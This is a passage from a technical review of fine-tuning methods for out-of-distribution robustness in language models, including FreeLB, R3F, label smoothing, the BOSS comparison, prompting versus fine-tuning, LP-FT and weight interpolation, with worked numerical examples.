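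Two of the three experiments used artificial distribution shifts. In one, half of the training articles were clean Wikipedia text and half were full web pages with their HTML code, and the models were tested on clean text. The method lowered perplexity from 4.71 to 4.43 for DistilBERT and from 3.93 to 3.66 for RoBERTa, where lower perplexity means the model gives the hidden words higher probabilities. The other experiment swapped gendered words in part of the data. Ordinary training removed the gender bias only when the swapped and original parts were about equally large, while the method worked even when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the original.

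The remaining experiment used natural domains from the Pile, a large text collection that includes film subtitles, scientific papers and GitHub comments. The researchers trained on 11 sources and tested on the other nine.

| Training of DistilBERT | Perplexity, training domains | Perplexity, new domains | Average score on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| One head per domain, each trained separately | 22.73 | 31.16 | 72.22 |
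| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
| Averaged heads, updated in turn | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

Updating the heads in turn gave statistically significantly lower perplexity on new domains than the other versions did. But perplexity fell by 22% on the training domains and by only 4% on new ones. A model that predicts familiar text so much better would normally do somewhat better on unfamiliar text too, so the gain may not be effective robustness. That link is not automatic, though, because the version that updates every head on every batch improved on the training domains and got worse on new ones. Peyrard and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinarily trained models that had the same perplexity on the training domains, which would have helped settle the question.

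The domains in this experiment are realistic, but the models predicted hidden words, which is not the firm's task. After fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, the gain was only 0.33 points. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the Pile's sources may be the wrong domains for those tasks, and they caution that much larger language models may behave differently.

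## Adversarial training, softened losses and the large side-by-side comparisons

FreeLB, R3F, label smoothing and focal loss need only the original training examples, whereas most of the methods so far also need something else, such as edited texts, a suspected shortcut or labelled domains. FreeLB and R3F make the model's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, while label smoothing and focal loss change how strongly training rewards confident predictions. All four are easy to add to any fine-tuning run, so they appear in the two largest comparisons of robustness methods for language.

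### FreeLB

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, called an embedding, before doing anything else. Adversarial training looks for a small change to these vectors that raises the loss as much as possible, and trains the model to give the right label anyway. With $X$ for the embeddings of a text, $\delta$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for its maximum length, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

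Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, change embeddings instead of words because a word swap may alter the right label, and only a human reader can check that reliably. They assume that a small enough change to the vectors leaves the label alone. For each batch, FreeLB (short for "free large-batch") works as follows:

1. Start with a small random change $\delta_0$.
2. Compute the loss at $X+\delta_t$, along with its gradients for the weights and for $\delta_t$.
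3. Store the weight gradient. Then move $\delta_t$ a short step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it has become longer than $\epsilon$.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. Standard adversarial training takes similar steps to find $\delta$ but trains only on the final version of each text. FreeLB also trains on the versions along the way, at almost no extra cost.

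OOD accuracy could improve because text from a new source often expresses the same things in different words, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A model that gives one label to all inputs with embeddings near that of "this kettle is a joy" should also give that label to "this kettle is a delight".

A linear classifier illustrates the limit of this reasoning. If the score is $w\cdot x$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the worst change of length $\epsilon$ lowers the margin $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Training therefore favours features that separate the labels by a large distance, because these need only small weights. If the word "refund" moves the representation further than "lovely" does, adversarial training does not steer the firm's model away from using it.

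Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, where the training and test data come from the same sources, so their results don't measure robustness to a new source. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains were notable because adversarial training usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers on ordinary images. On the development data for RTE, a small NLI dataset, FreeLB raised the median of five RoBERTa-large runs by 2.5 points.

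### R3F

R3F replaces the search for a harmful change with random noise. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, run each text through the model twice, once as it is and once with noise $z$ added to its embeddings, and penalise the difference between the two predictions:

$$L_{\text{R3F}}=L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(X)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(X+z)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}_S(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c(p_c-q_c)\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

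The noise comes from a normal or a uniform distribution. With two labels, if the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on the clean text and 0.8 on the noisy text, the penalty is about 0.08 before multiplying by $\lambda$.

Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call representational collapse, where fine-tuning degrades general features the model learned in pretraining. The model might need those features on a new source. To measure the damage, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a linear layer on its representations for each of six other GLUE tasks. Plain fine-tuning gave the worst results on every task, and R3F or a close variant gave the best. This supports the idea of collapse, but the experiment tested transfer to new tasks, while the firm needs the model to do the same task on a new source.

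The R3F paper's closest experiment to an OOD test trained XLM-R Large, a multilingual model, on English NLI and tested it in 15 languages. Averaged over five runs, R3F raised accuracy by 0.3 points in English and by about 0.4 in the other 14 languages. The gain in the other languages was hardly larger than the gain in English, so there is little sign of effective robustness.

R3F needs little extra compute. Aghajanyan and colleagues count the equivalent of 3 forward passes per training step for plain fine-tuning, 4 for R3F and at least 6 for FreeLB.

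However, random noise is a much weaker test of a model than a worst-case change of the same length. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) points out that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient. A review of 50 tokens with 768 numbers per token has 38,400 dimensions, so the typical cosine between a random vector and the gradient is $1/\sqrt{38{,}400}$, or about 0.005. To a first approximation, the worst-case change affects the loss about 200 times as much as random noise.

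### Label smoothing and focal loss

Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the correct label. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to all the labels. With $K$ labels, $q_k$ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise, and a smoothing factor $\epsilon$, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{LS}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left((1-\epsilon)q_k+\frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)\ln p_k.$$

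With three labels and $\epsilon=0.1$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others. Apart from constants, this is the ordinary loss plus a penalty that pulls predictions towards equal probabilities. It might help on OOD data because a model with no incentive to become ever more certain may put less weight on features peculiar to its training data.

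Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p_y)^\gamma\ln p_y.$$

With $\gamma=2$, an example at $p_y=0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one at $p_y=0.1$ keeps 81%. Examples that follow a shortcut are easy for a model that relies on it, so focal loss should shift training towards the exceptions. This resembles Just Train Twice in a single training run, and it can likewise put too much weight on mislabelled examples. Researchers also use focal loss for rare classes. Górski and colleagues did so in their Polish safety classifier because most of the public datasets they pooled had labels only for hate.

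The refund example gives a reason to expect little from either loss. With plain training, the simplified model that uses only whether a review mentions a refund learns to give reviews that do a probability of 0.90 of being negative. Label smoothing with $\epsilon=0.1$ lowers this to 0.86, and focal loss with $\gamma=2$ lowers it to about 0.69. The model still predicts "negative" for every such review, so its accuracy doesn't change. A real network weighs many features, so its predictions could change, but neither formula distinguishes a shortcut from good evidence.

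Label smoothing has a better record on other measures. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) found that it made BERT more robust to attacks that replace words. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that it helps larger models stay calibrated during fine-tuning, so that their confidence matches their accuracy. The exception is models with large vocabularies and small internal representations. A firm that sends tweets to a human reader when the model is uncertain might value better calibration even if accuracy stays the same.

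### The BOSS comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested these two losses and FreeLB on BOSS, along with EDA's random word edits and an ensemble that trains the main model alongside a biased one. They did not apply EDA or the ensemble to named entity recognition or question answering. The table shows changes in points relative to plain fine-tuning, calculated from the scores in their preprint. It omits EDA's toxicity results for reasons explained below.

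| Method | OOD sets | Better | Worse | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 15 | 9 | 6 | +0.92 | +6.08 (AdvCivil) | −2.44 (CoNLL) |
| Label smoothing | 15 | 7 | 8 | −0.24 | +2.30 (ContractNLI) | −3.55 (SemEval) |
| Focal loss | 15 | 8 | 6 | −0.44 | +2.48 (E-NER) | −8.06 (CoNLL) |
| EDA | 6 | 2 | 4 | −1.94 | +9.19 (ContractNLI) | −16.92 (WANLI) |
| Bias ensemble | 9 | 1 | 8 | −10.53 | +5.08 (SemEval) | −45.53 (WANLI) |

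Yuan and colleagues identify FreeLB as the most effective of the five methods, but in the abstract of their final NeurIPS version they keep the preprint's overall conclusion of no significant improvement.

Some of the preprint's numbers look wrong. EDA's four toxicity scores match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely, so the EDA row is probably a copy of the baseline. The ensemble scores 17.79% on both ContractNLI and WANLI, which are unrelated datasets. Excluding those two datasets reduces its average loss from 10.5 points to 4.3.

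The size of the models is also unclear. Yuan and colleagues state that they used T5-base, with about 220 million parameters, and DeBERTa-base for named entities. Yet the plain fine-tuning scores, including the T5-large sentiment scores given earlier, are identical to those in their dataset-selection tables, whose captions name T5-large and DeBERTa-large. If the baseline used large models and the robustness methods used base models, the comparison would be unfair to the methods. This mismatch seems unlikely, because FreeLB scored slightly higher than the baseline on four of the five ID test sets.

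### How solid FreeLB's lead is

FreeLB's average gain depends heavily on one dataset.

| Task | ID change | OOD changes | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.45 | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 | +0.01 |
| Toxicity | −1.52 | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 | +1.23 |
| NLI | +0.43 | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 | +1.36 |
| Named entities | +0.19 | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 | +0.90 |
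| Question answering | +0.37 | AdversarialQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 | +1.08 |

AdvCivil alone accounts for 44% of the total gain, and without it the average gain falls from 0.92 to 0.55 points. Because AdvCivil is adversarial, a gain there is poor evidence about natural shift. Plainly fine-tuned models also do better on AdvCivil as their accuracy on the original comments falls. FreeLB lost 1.5 points on those comments, so some of its 6-point gain on AdvCivil may reflect that trend.

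FreeLB's second-largest gain, from 37.06% to 40.94% accuracy on ContractNLI, which uses legal contracts as premises, is also doubtful. T0-3B and T5-3B, neither fine-tuned on the task, both scored exactly 46.29%, most likely by giving every pair the same label. If so, a constant answer would beat both plain fine-tuning and FreeLB. The same explanation fits EDA's apparent 9-point gain, to 46.25%. Without AdvCivil and ContractNLI, FreeLB's average gain falls to 0.29 points.

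FreeLB did gain 0.88 points on average across the nine OOD sets that are neither adversarial nor machine-generated, and it improved results on six of them. Its average gain was also positive for every task, though barely for sentiment, the task that matters to the firm. It lost two points on the SemEval tweets.

Yuan and colleagues do not give the variation between seeds for this comparison. With one run per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the earlier formula gives a standard error of $s\sqrt2$ for a single test set. The three OOD scores for a task come from the same trained model, so their errors may be anywhere from independent to completely shared. The standard error of the 15-set average then lies between

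$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{15}}\quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}.$$

If $s=1$ point, the standard error is 0.37 to 0.63 points, and FreeLB's gain is 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors. If $s=2$ points, the standard error is 0.73 to 1.26 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. FreeLB may well improve OOD accuracy by about a point, but one run per method is not enough to establish that.

The results suggest that the variation is not small. FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing work in different ways, yet all three gained between 1.0 and 1.6 points on SST and lost between 1.1 and 1.6 on Implicit Hate. Yuan and colleagues take such patterns as evidence that the methods have consistent effects on particular datasets. But all three are compared with the same baseline, and a baseline run that happened to be weak on SST and strong on Implicit Hate would produce the same pattern.

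The preprint also gives two sets of toxicity scores for what should be the same plain model. Plain fine-tuning scores 50.67% on AdvCivil in the comparison with prompted models and 57.47% elsewhere. This 6.8-point gap is larger than FreeLB's gain over the higher baseline. If the two baselines are runs of the same recipe, FreeLB's largest gain is within the noise. Otherwise, they may be models of different sizes, in which case one is mislabelled.

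A larger model with plain fine-tuning did better than any of the five methods. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, on the full training sets. It beat the smaller model by an average of 2.8 points on 12 OOD sets, compared with a gain of 0.9 for FreeLB on the same sets. These averages exclude named-entity recognition, for which T5 is poorly suited. The larger model needs more compute for every tweet it labels, whereas FreeLB needs more only during training.

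### More than 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), covers only question answering but evaluates many more models, over 350 in total, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. It uses 16 datasets, with SQuAD as the ID dataset. The other 15 include the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon passages that BOSS left out, as well as medical articles, film plots and school textbooks. All models except the zero-shot ones used SQuAD examples.

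Awadalla and colleagues measured each model's effective robustness from its SQuAD score and its average OOD score. Models trained with FreeLB and R3F followed the same trend as fully fine-tuned models. So did models trained with two kinds of adapter, prefix tuning and LoRA, which are parameter-efficient methods that train only a small number of weights. Encoder and decoder models with the same kind of output layer also shared one trend. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness.

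This result is compatible with FreeLB's average OOD gain of 1.08 points on question answering in BOSS, because FreeLB also raised the ID score, on SQuAD, from 93.14 to 93.51. If OOD scores follow ID scores with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, that increase predicts a gain of about 1.4 points at OOD scores around 50. The slightly better ID score is therefore enough to explain FreeLB's OOD gain.

Zero-shot and in-context models departed from the trend, with clearly higher OOD scores than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Models fine-tuned on a few examples were also more robust if they generated the answer from a prompt, but not if they used a new output layer to mark the answer in the passage. For the GPT models in this group, effective robustness fell as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

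Higher effective robustness did not mean more correct answers. The best fine-tuned model had about the same average OOD score as the best in-context model and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. On SearchQA, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were the only zero-shot or in-context models with an advantage in effective robustness. On these figures alone, the firm would have no reason to prefer an in-context model unless it lacked the labelled data for fine-tuning.

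### Objections to the two studies

The two studies tested very few robustness methods. Yuan and colleagues tested five in BOSS, leaving out methods based on causal reasoning because researchers usually apply those when data are scarce. Awadalla and colleagues tested two. Neither study covers GroupDRO or invariant risk minimisation, for example, so their results cannot show that robustness methods in general fail. The evidence for that broader claim comes from the separate experiments in earlier sections, where those methods also helped little under natural shifts.

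Limited hyperparameter tuning is a more serious problem. Awadalla and colleagues used one fixed configuration each for FreeLB and R3F. FreeLB had a learning rate of 0.000005, a sixth of the rate for plain fine-tuning, and both trained for two epochs, so FreeLB may have stopped too early. The R3F penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the noise, so it may have had almost no effect at the noise scale they used, 0.00001. If dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, differed between the two passes, the penalty would mostly have measured the effect of dropout.

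Some of the BOSS results look like failed training runs. EDA lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, the in-distribution dataset, from 89.40% to 65.57%. When Gokhale and colleagues applied EDA to SNLI, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. The ensemble's 50.72% on Amazon reviews is also unlikely to be the best the method can do. These scores are weak evidence about either method. FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing stayed close to the baseline in distribution, so their results are more trustworthy, though better settings might still have helped them.

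Awadalla and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained most fine-tuned models only once and used one source of training data. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times to check for variation between runs, the average effective robustness hardly changed. Averaging over 15 test sets probably helped keep it stable. The second limitation remains, since FreeLB and R3F might do better on classification, where their designers had tested them most. On the classification tasks in BOSS, FreeLB gained nothing on sentiment, and its gain on toxicity came from the AdvCivil test set.

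Both studies tested the robustness methods only on models with well under a billion parameters. Larger models start from better features, so the methods could have less to add or more to preserve.

### What a fair rerun would need

A rerun on current models would have to meet the earlier conditions for a fair comparison, including natural test sets that postdate the models' pretraining data. It would also have to cover several models of different sizes, more than one task, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Each method would need a search over its own settings, such as perturbation size, and enough runs to detect a gain of about one point.

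If $s=2$ points and errors are completely shared within each of five tasks, seven runs per method would bring the standard error of the average below half a point. Yuan and colleagues published their data and a script for the method comparison, which would save some work, but most of their test sets are now old enough that they may have been included in models' training data.

No study seems to have done all this yet. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still cites the 2023 BOSS comparison for evidence on these methods.

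*Small Data, Big Noise*, the closest recent work, combines adversarial training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning on small datasets. It reports better results on noisy inputs and unseen domains, and much larger gains under noise than with full fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues tested FreeLB and parameter-efficient methods separately, so their negative result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining them. However, the advantage over full fine-tuning comes from noisy conditions, and the typos and word changes used as noise are synthetic shifts.

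Other recent work tries versions of the same idea that need less compute. *NEFTune* (2023) adds random noise to the embeddings when fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions. It uses a noise scale from the adversarial-training literature but does not search for a worst case or compare two predictions. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that judges logical arguments regardless of their content. With a base-sized model, a configuration with FreeLB and one with a simpler consistency penalty both scored 57.53, so the team dropped FreeLB to save compute when it moved to a larger model. A firm that wants to try this family of methods on its reviews could reasonably start with the simpler penalty.

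## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

R3F is meant to protect what a model learned in pretraining by penalising its sensitivity to noise. A developer can do this more directly by limiting how far fine-tuning changes the weights. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than the firm's reviews, so a model that stays close to its pretrained state may keep abilities it needs on tweets. The strictest limit is to leave the weights unchanged and prompt a general-purpose model.

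### Prompting larger models

On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared their plainly fine-tuned small models with larger models prompted with an instruction and a few worked examples from the ID dataset. The table gives the ID score for each task and the average score over its three OOD datasets for two of the prompted models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Meta's LLaMA-7B.

| Task | Small, fine-tuned: ID | OOD | text-davinci-003, prompted: ID | OOD | LLaMA-7B, prompted: ID | OOD |
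|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 47.8 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 39.8 | 30.3 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers should fine-tune a small model for ID data and prompt a large one for OOD data. Whether prompting is better for OOD data depends heavily on the large model used. Out of 15 OOD datasets, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned models on nine, GPT-3.5-turbo on seven and LLaMA-7B on three.

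It also depends on the choice of datasets. BOSS favours datasets on which a fine-tuned T5-large did badly, which puts fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. On the six adversarial or machine-generated sets, text-davinci-003 led by an average of 10.9 points. On the other nine it led by 5.0 points, but by only 1.6 without SearchQA, a set of quiz questions whose answers a large model may have memorised.

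The gap is large for the firm's own problem. On the SemEval tweets, text-davinci-003 led the fine-tuned model by 19 points, though contamination may explain part of that lead. Worked examples in the prompt account for only about 2 points of it, and they lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the tweets by 3 points.

### Comparisons with the same model

A prompted model that is hundreds of times larger than the fine-tuned one may do better because of its size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* by comparing both methods on the same models. They gave each of seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 NLI examples, either in the prompt or as training data for 40 epochs. They repeated this with ten samples of examples and tested the models on the word-overlap pairs in HANS.

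With 16 examples from RTE and checkpoints chosen by in-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, but prompting led by 2 points at 30 billion. With examples from MultiNLI, fine-tuning led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes and tied with prompting at 30 billion. In the RTE experiments, however, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuned models of up to 2.7 billion parameters by 8 to 11 points, so comparing only those models would make prompting look more robust.

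Mosbach and colleagues also state that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion parameters, but these figures do not support that. Some of their plots choose checkpoints by accuracy on HANS itself, which favours fine-tuning because each run offers many checkpoints. They found that 50 random HANS examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints. So few are enough because accuracy on HANS can differ by tens of points between checkpoints. An accuracy estimate from 50 tweets has a standard error of about 7 points, so the firm would need more tweets to detect a small gain.

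Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a clear advantage for prompting, but on a different kind of test. They tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw conclusions from new facts. One dataset has statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must then judge whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put the whole training set in the prompt (an eighth of it for the largest datasets).

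In the test on fictional celebrities, some names had appeared only before their descriptions in the fine-tuning data. When asked to choose the name that follows a description, the fine-tuned model was almost never right and always preferred names that had come after descriptions in training. The prompted model was nearly perfect. Prompting had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons and almost none when the model had to reason about a category from a single fact.

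Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model write out the inferences that followed from the training set and adding them to the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than prompting.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed meaning from the task by using strings from artificial grammars. They tested whether 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, gave grammatical strings a higher probability than corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the training language. On other languages the two did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the training one. On MultiNLI, however, they found that fine-tuning generalised better, as Mosbach and colleagues had.

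| Study | Same model for both approaches | Examples | OOD test | Better OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | no | full training set against a few in the prompt | datasets from other sources | depends on the prompted model |
| Mosbach and colleagues | yes | 16 for each | pairs that defeat a shortcut | fine-tuning or neither |
| Lampinen and colleagues | yes | whole training set for each, with some subsampling in prompts | reversals and deductions | prompting |
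| Ghosh and colleagues | yes | up to 1,024 for each | related artificial languages | neither |

None of the three matched comparisons involves a natural shift like the one from reviews to tweets. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini lost accuracy on hard NLI sets after fine-tuning, but the prompted versions in that comparison also reasoned step by step. The firm therefore has little basis for predicting which approach will work better on tweets for a given model, and only a test on labelled tweets can reliably show this. The firm may choose based on cost anyway, because a prompted model has to process its worked examples again for every tweet.

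### Robustness that fades during training

If prompting does turn out better, it is probably because fine-tuning damaged something. Andreassen and colleagues looked for this damage by measuring effective robustness after every epoch while they fine-tuned image networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The OOD accuracy of pretrained networks rose above what the usual trend predicts from ID accuracy, then fell back towards it as training continued. Networks that started from random weights never rose much above the trend, so the temporary advantage came from pretraining. It was greater for larger networks and for more varied pretraining data.

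At their peak, the pretrained networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. By the end of training, this advantage had disappeared on ImageNetV2, a close replica of ImageNet's test set, but some of it remained on two test sets that differ more from ImageNet.

Stopping training at the peak to preserve effective robustness would be a mistake. OOD accuracy kept rising after the peak, but effective robustness fell because OOD accuracy rose less than the trend predicts for the accompanying rise in ID accuracy. A firm that stopped early would have a model with higher effective robustness that labels fewer tweets correctly. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high ID accuracy, and none worked.

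### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation for why fine-tuning can hurt performance on shifted data. A new output layer starts with random or zero weights. As this layer learns, the layers below it change to compensate for its errors, but only in ways that the training data require. Features that matter for other data stay the same and no longer fit the rest of the model.

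A model with one feature is enough to illustrate this. Let $x_1$ measure how favourable a text's ordinary wording is and $x_2$ how favourable its slang is, and suppose that the correct sentiment score is $2x_1+2x_2$. The model predicts

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2).$$

Pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$, which is ideal, and the new output weight $v$ starts at 0. The reviews contain no slang, so $x_2=0$ throughout training.

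Linear probing trains only the output weight. It finds $v=2$, which gives the correct score for reviews and tweets alike.

Full fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, but $b_2$ has no gradient because $x_2$ is always zero. With squared loss and very small steps, the updates to $v$ and $b_1$ are linked in such a way that $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Training ends when $vb_1=2$, which gives $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. The model now predicts

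$$f(x)=2x_1+1.25x_2.$$

The model is still perfect on reviews but gives slang too little weight. A tweet with $x_1=-0.5$ and $x_2=0.7$ has a correct score of 0.4, which is positive, but the model gives it about $-0.13$.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for linear models, full fine-tuning does worse out of distribution than linear probing at every point in training if the pretrained features are good and the out-of-distribution data include directions absent from the training data. Early stopping therefore does not help. Full fine-tuning does better in distribution when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

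Two observations suggest that distortion explains only part of the loss of robustness. In the example, the weight for slang does not move, but in a real network that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on animal photographs, the features of OOD images moved almost as far as those of ID images (average distances of 0.0167 and 0.0188). Andreassen and colleagues also saw effective robustness decline when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged.

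### Training the last layer first

In the example, full fine-tuning does no harm if $v$ starts at 2, since the error on reviews is already zero and nothing changes. The procedure called LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning, applies this idea:

1. Attach a new output layer, freeze the rest of the network and train the layer on the reviews.
2. Unfreeze everything and fine-tune from there, usually with a smaller learning rate than for plain fine-tuning.

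Kumar and colleagues tested it on ten image distribution shifts. They chose the learning rate and stopping point by in-distribution accuracy, except for the results in the last column.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy with settings chosen on OOD data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | n/a |

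The gain of almost 10 points over plain fine-tuning is far larger than anything FreeLB achieved on BOSS, but it was measured on images. The gain also depends on the type of shift. Most of linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning came from three of the ten test sets, and full fine-tuning did better on the two that closely imitate the training data.

Tomihari and Sato (2024) analysed LP-FT in transformers in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* and concluded that it is effective for language models. They give a second reason why it changes the features so little. $V_0$ denotes the output layer's weights when full fine-tuning begins. To a first approximation, the change in a text's features is proportional to $V_0$ and to the remaining prediction error, while the resulting change in the label scores depends on the square of $V_0$. Linear probing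 reduces the error and makes $V_0$ much larger, so a small change in the features is enough to correct the scores. LP-FT also worsens calibration, which a developer can correct by dividing all the scores by one fitted number.

A model that writes its answer as a word, such as "positive", needs no new output layer, so LP-FT is less useful for it. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on 16 RTE examples, reusing the pretrained output layer gave better results overall than attaching a new one. The distortion theory predicts this result, but another possible explanation is that 16 examples are too few to train a new layer well.

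### Penalties and random resets

Another approach adds the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while this penalty pulls it towards its pretrained value. (A new output layer has no pretrained value, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.) Suppose that, for a single weight, the loss on the reviews is roughly $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, where $\hat\theta$ is the value that plain fine-tuning would choose and $h$ says how much the reviews depend on it. The penalised solution is

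$$\theta=\frac{h\,\hat\theta+\lambda\,\theta_0}{h+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a weight with $h=4$ moves four-fifths of the way to $\hat\theta$, and one with $h=0.25$ moves one-fifth of the way. The penalty therefore protects weights that hardly affect the reviews, such as those for slang. It does little against a shortcut, because if "refund" helps a lot with reviews, the weights behind it have a large $h$ and move almost as far as they would without the penalty.

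Mixout gets a similar effect from random resets. At each training step, it returns each weight to its pretrained value with probability $p$ and enlarges the changes in the others so that the average stays the same:

$$\tilde\theta_i=\begin{cases}\theta_{0,i} & \text{with probability } p,\\[4pt] \theta_{0,i}+\dfrac{\theta_i-\theta_{0,i}}{1-p} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a weight has gone from 0.20 to 0.26 and $p=0.5$, Mixout uses 0.20 in half of the steps and 0.32 in the rest. The resets disturb the predictions more the further a weight has moved, and this favors small changes during training. For the same quadratic loss, the extra loss averages $\tfrac{p}{1-p}\cdot\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, which is a distance penalty that grows with $h$. In its original experiments, Mixout made fine-tuning BERT on small GLUE datasets more stable, but this in-distribution benefit does not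 establish that the method helps on a new source.

Developers of chat models usually penalise changes in the output probabilities instead of the weights, as the next section explains.

### Interpolating old and new weights

WiSE-FT waits until fine-tuning is over and then moves the model part of the way back. With $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned weights and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

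Suppose a linear classifier adds a text's tone scores for ordinary wording and slang, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. A positive review scores 0.5 for ordinary wording and −0.4 for slang, and a positive tweet scores −0.2 and 0.8.

| Model | Weight on wording | Weight on slang | Score of the review | Score of the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ($\alpha=0$) | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.20 | +0.72 |
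| Halfway ($\alpha=0.5$) | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.36 | +0.24 |
| Fine-tuned ($\alpha=1$) | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.92 | −0.24 |

The pretrained model misclassifies the review and the fine-tuned model misclassifies the tweet, but both errors have small margins and both correct predictions have large ones. The interpolated model therefore classifies both texts correctly for any $\alpha$ between about 0.18 and 0.75. If the errors had the larger margins, interpolation would make the results worse.

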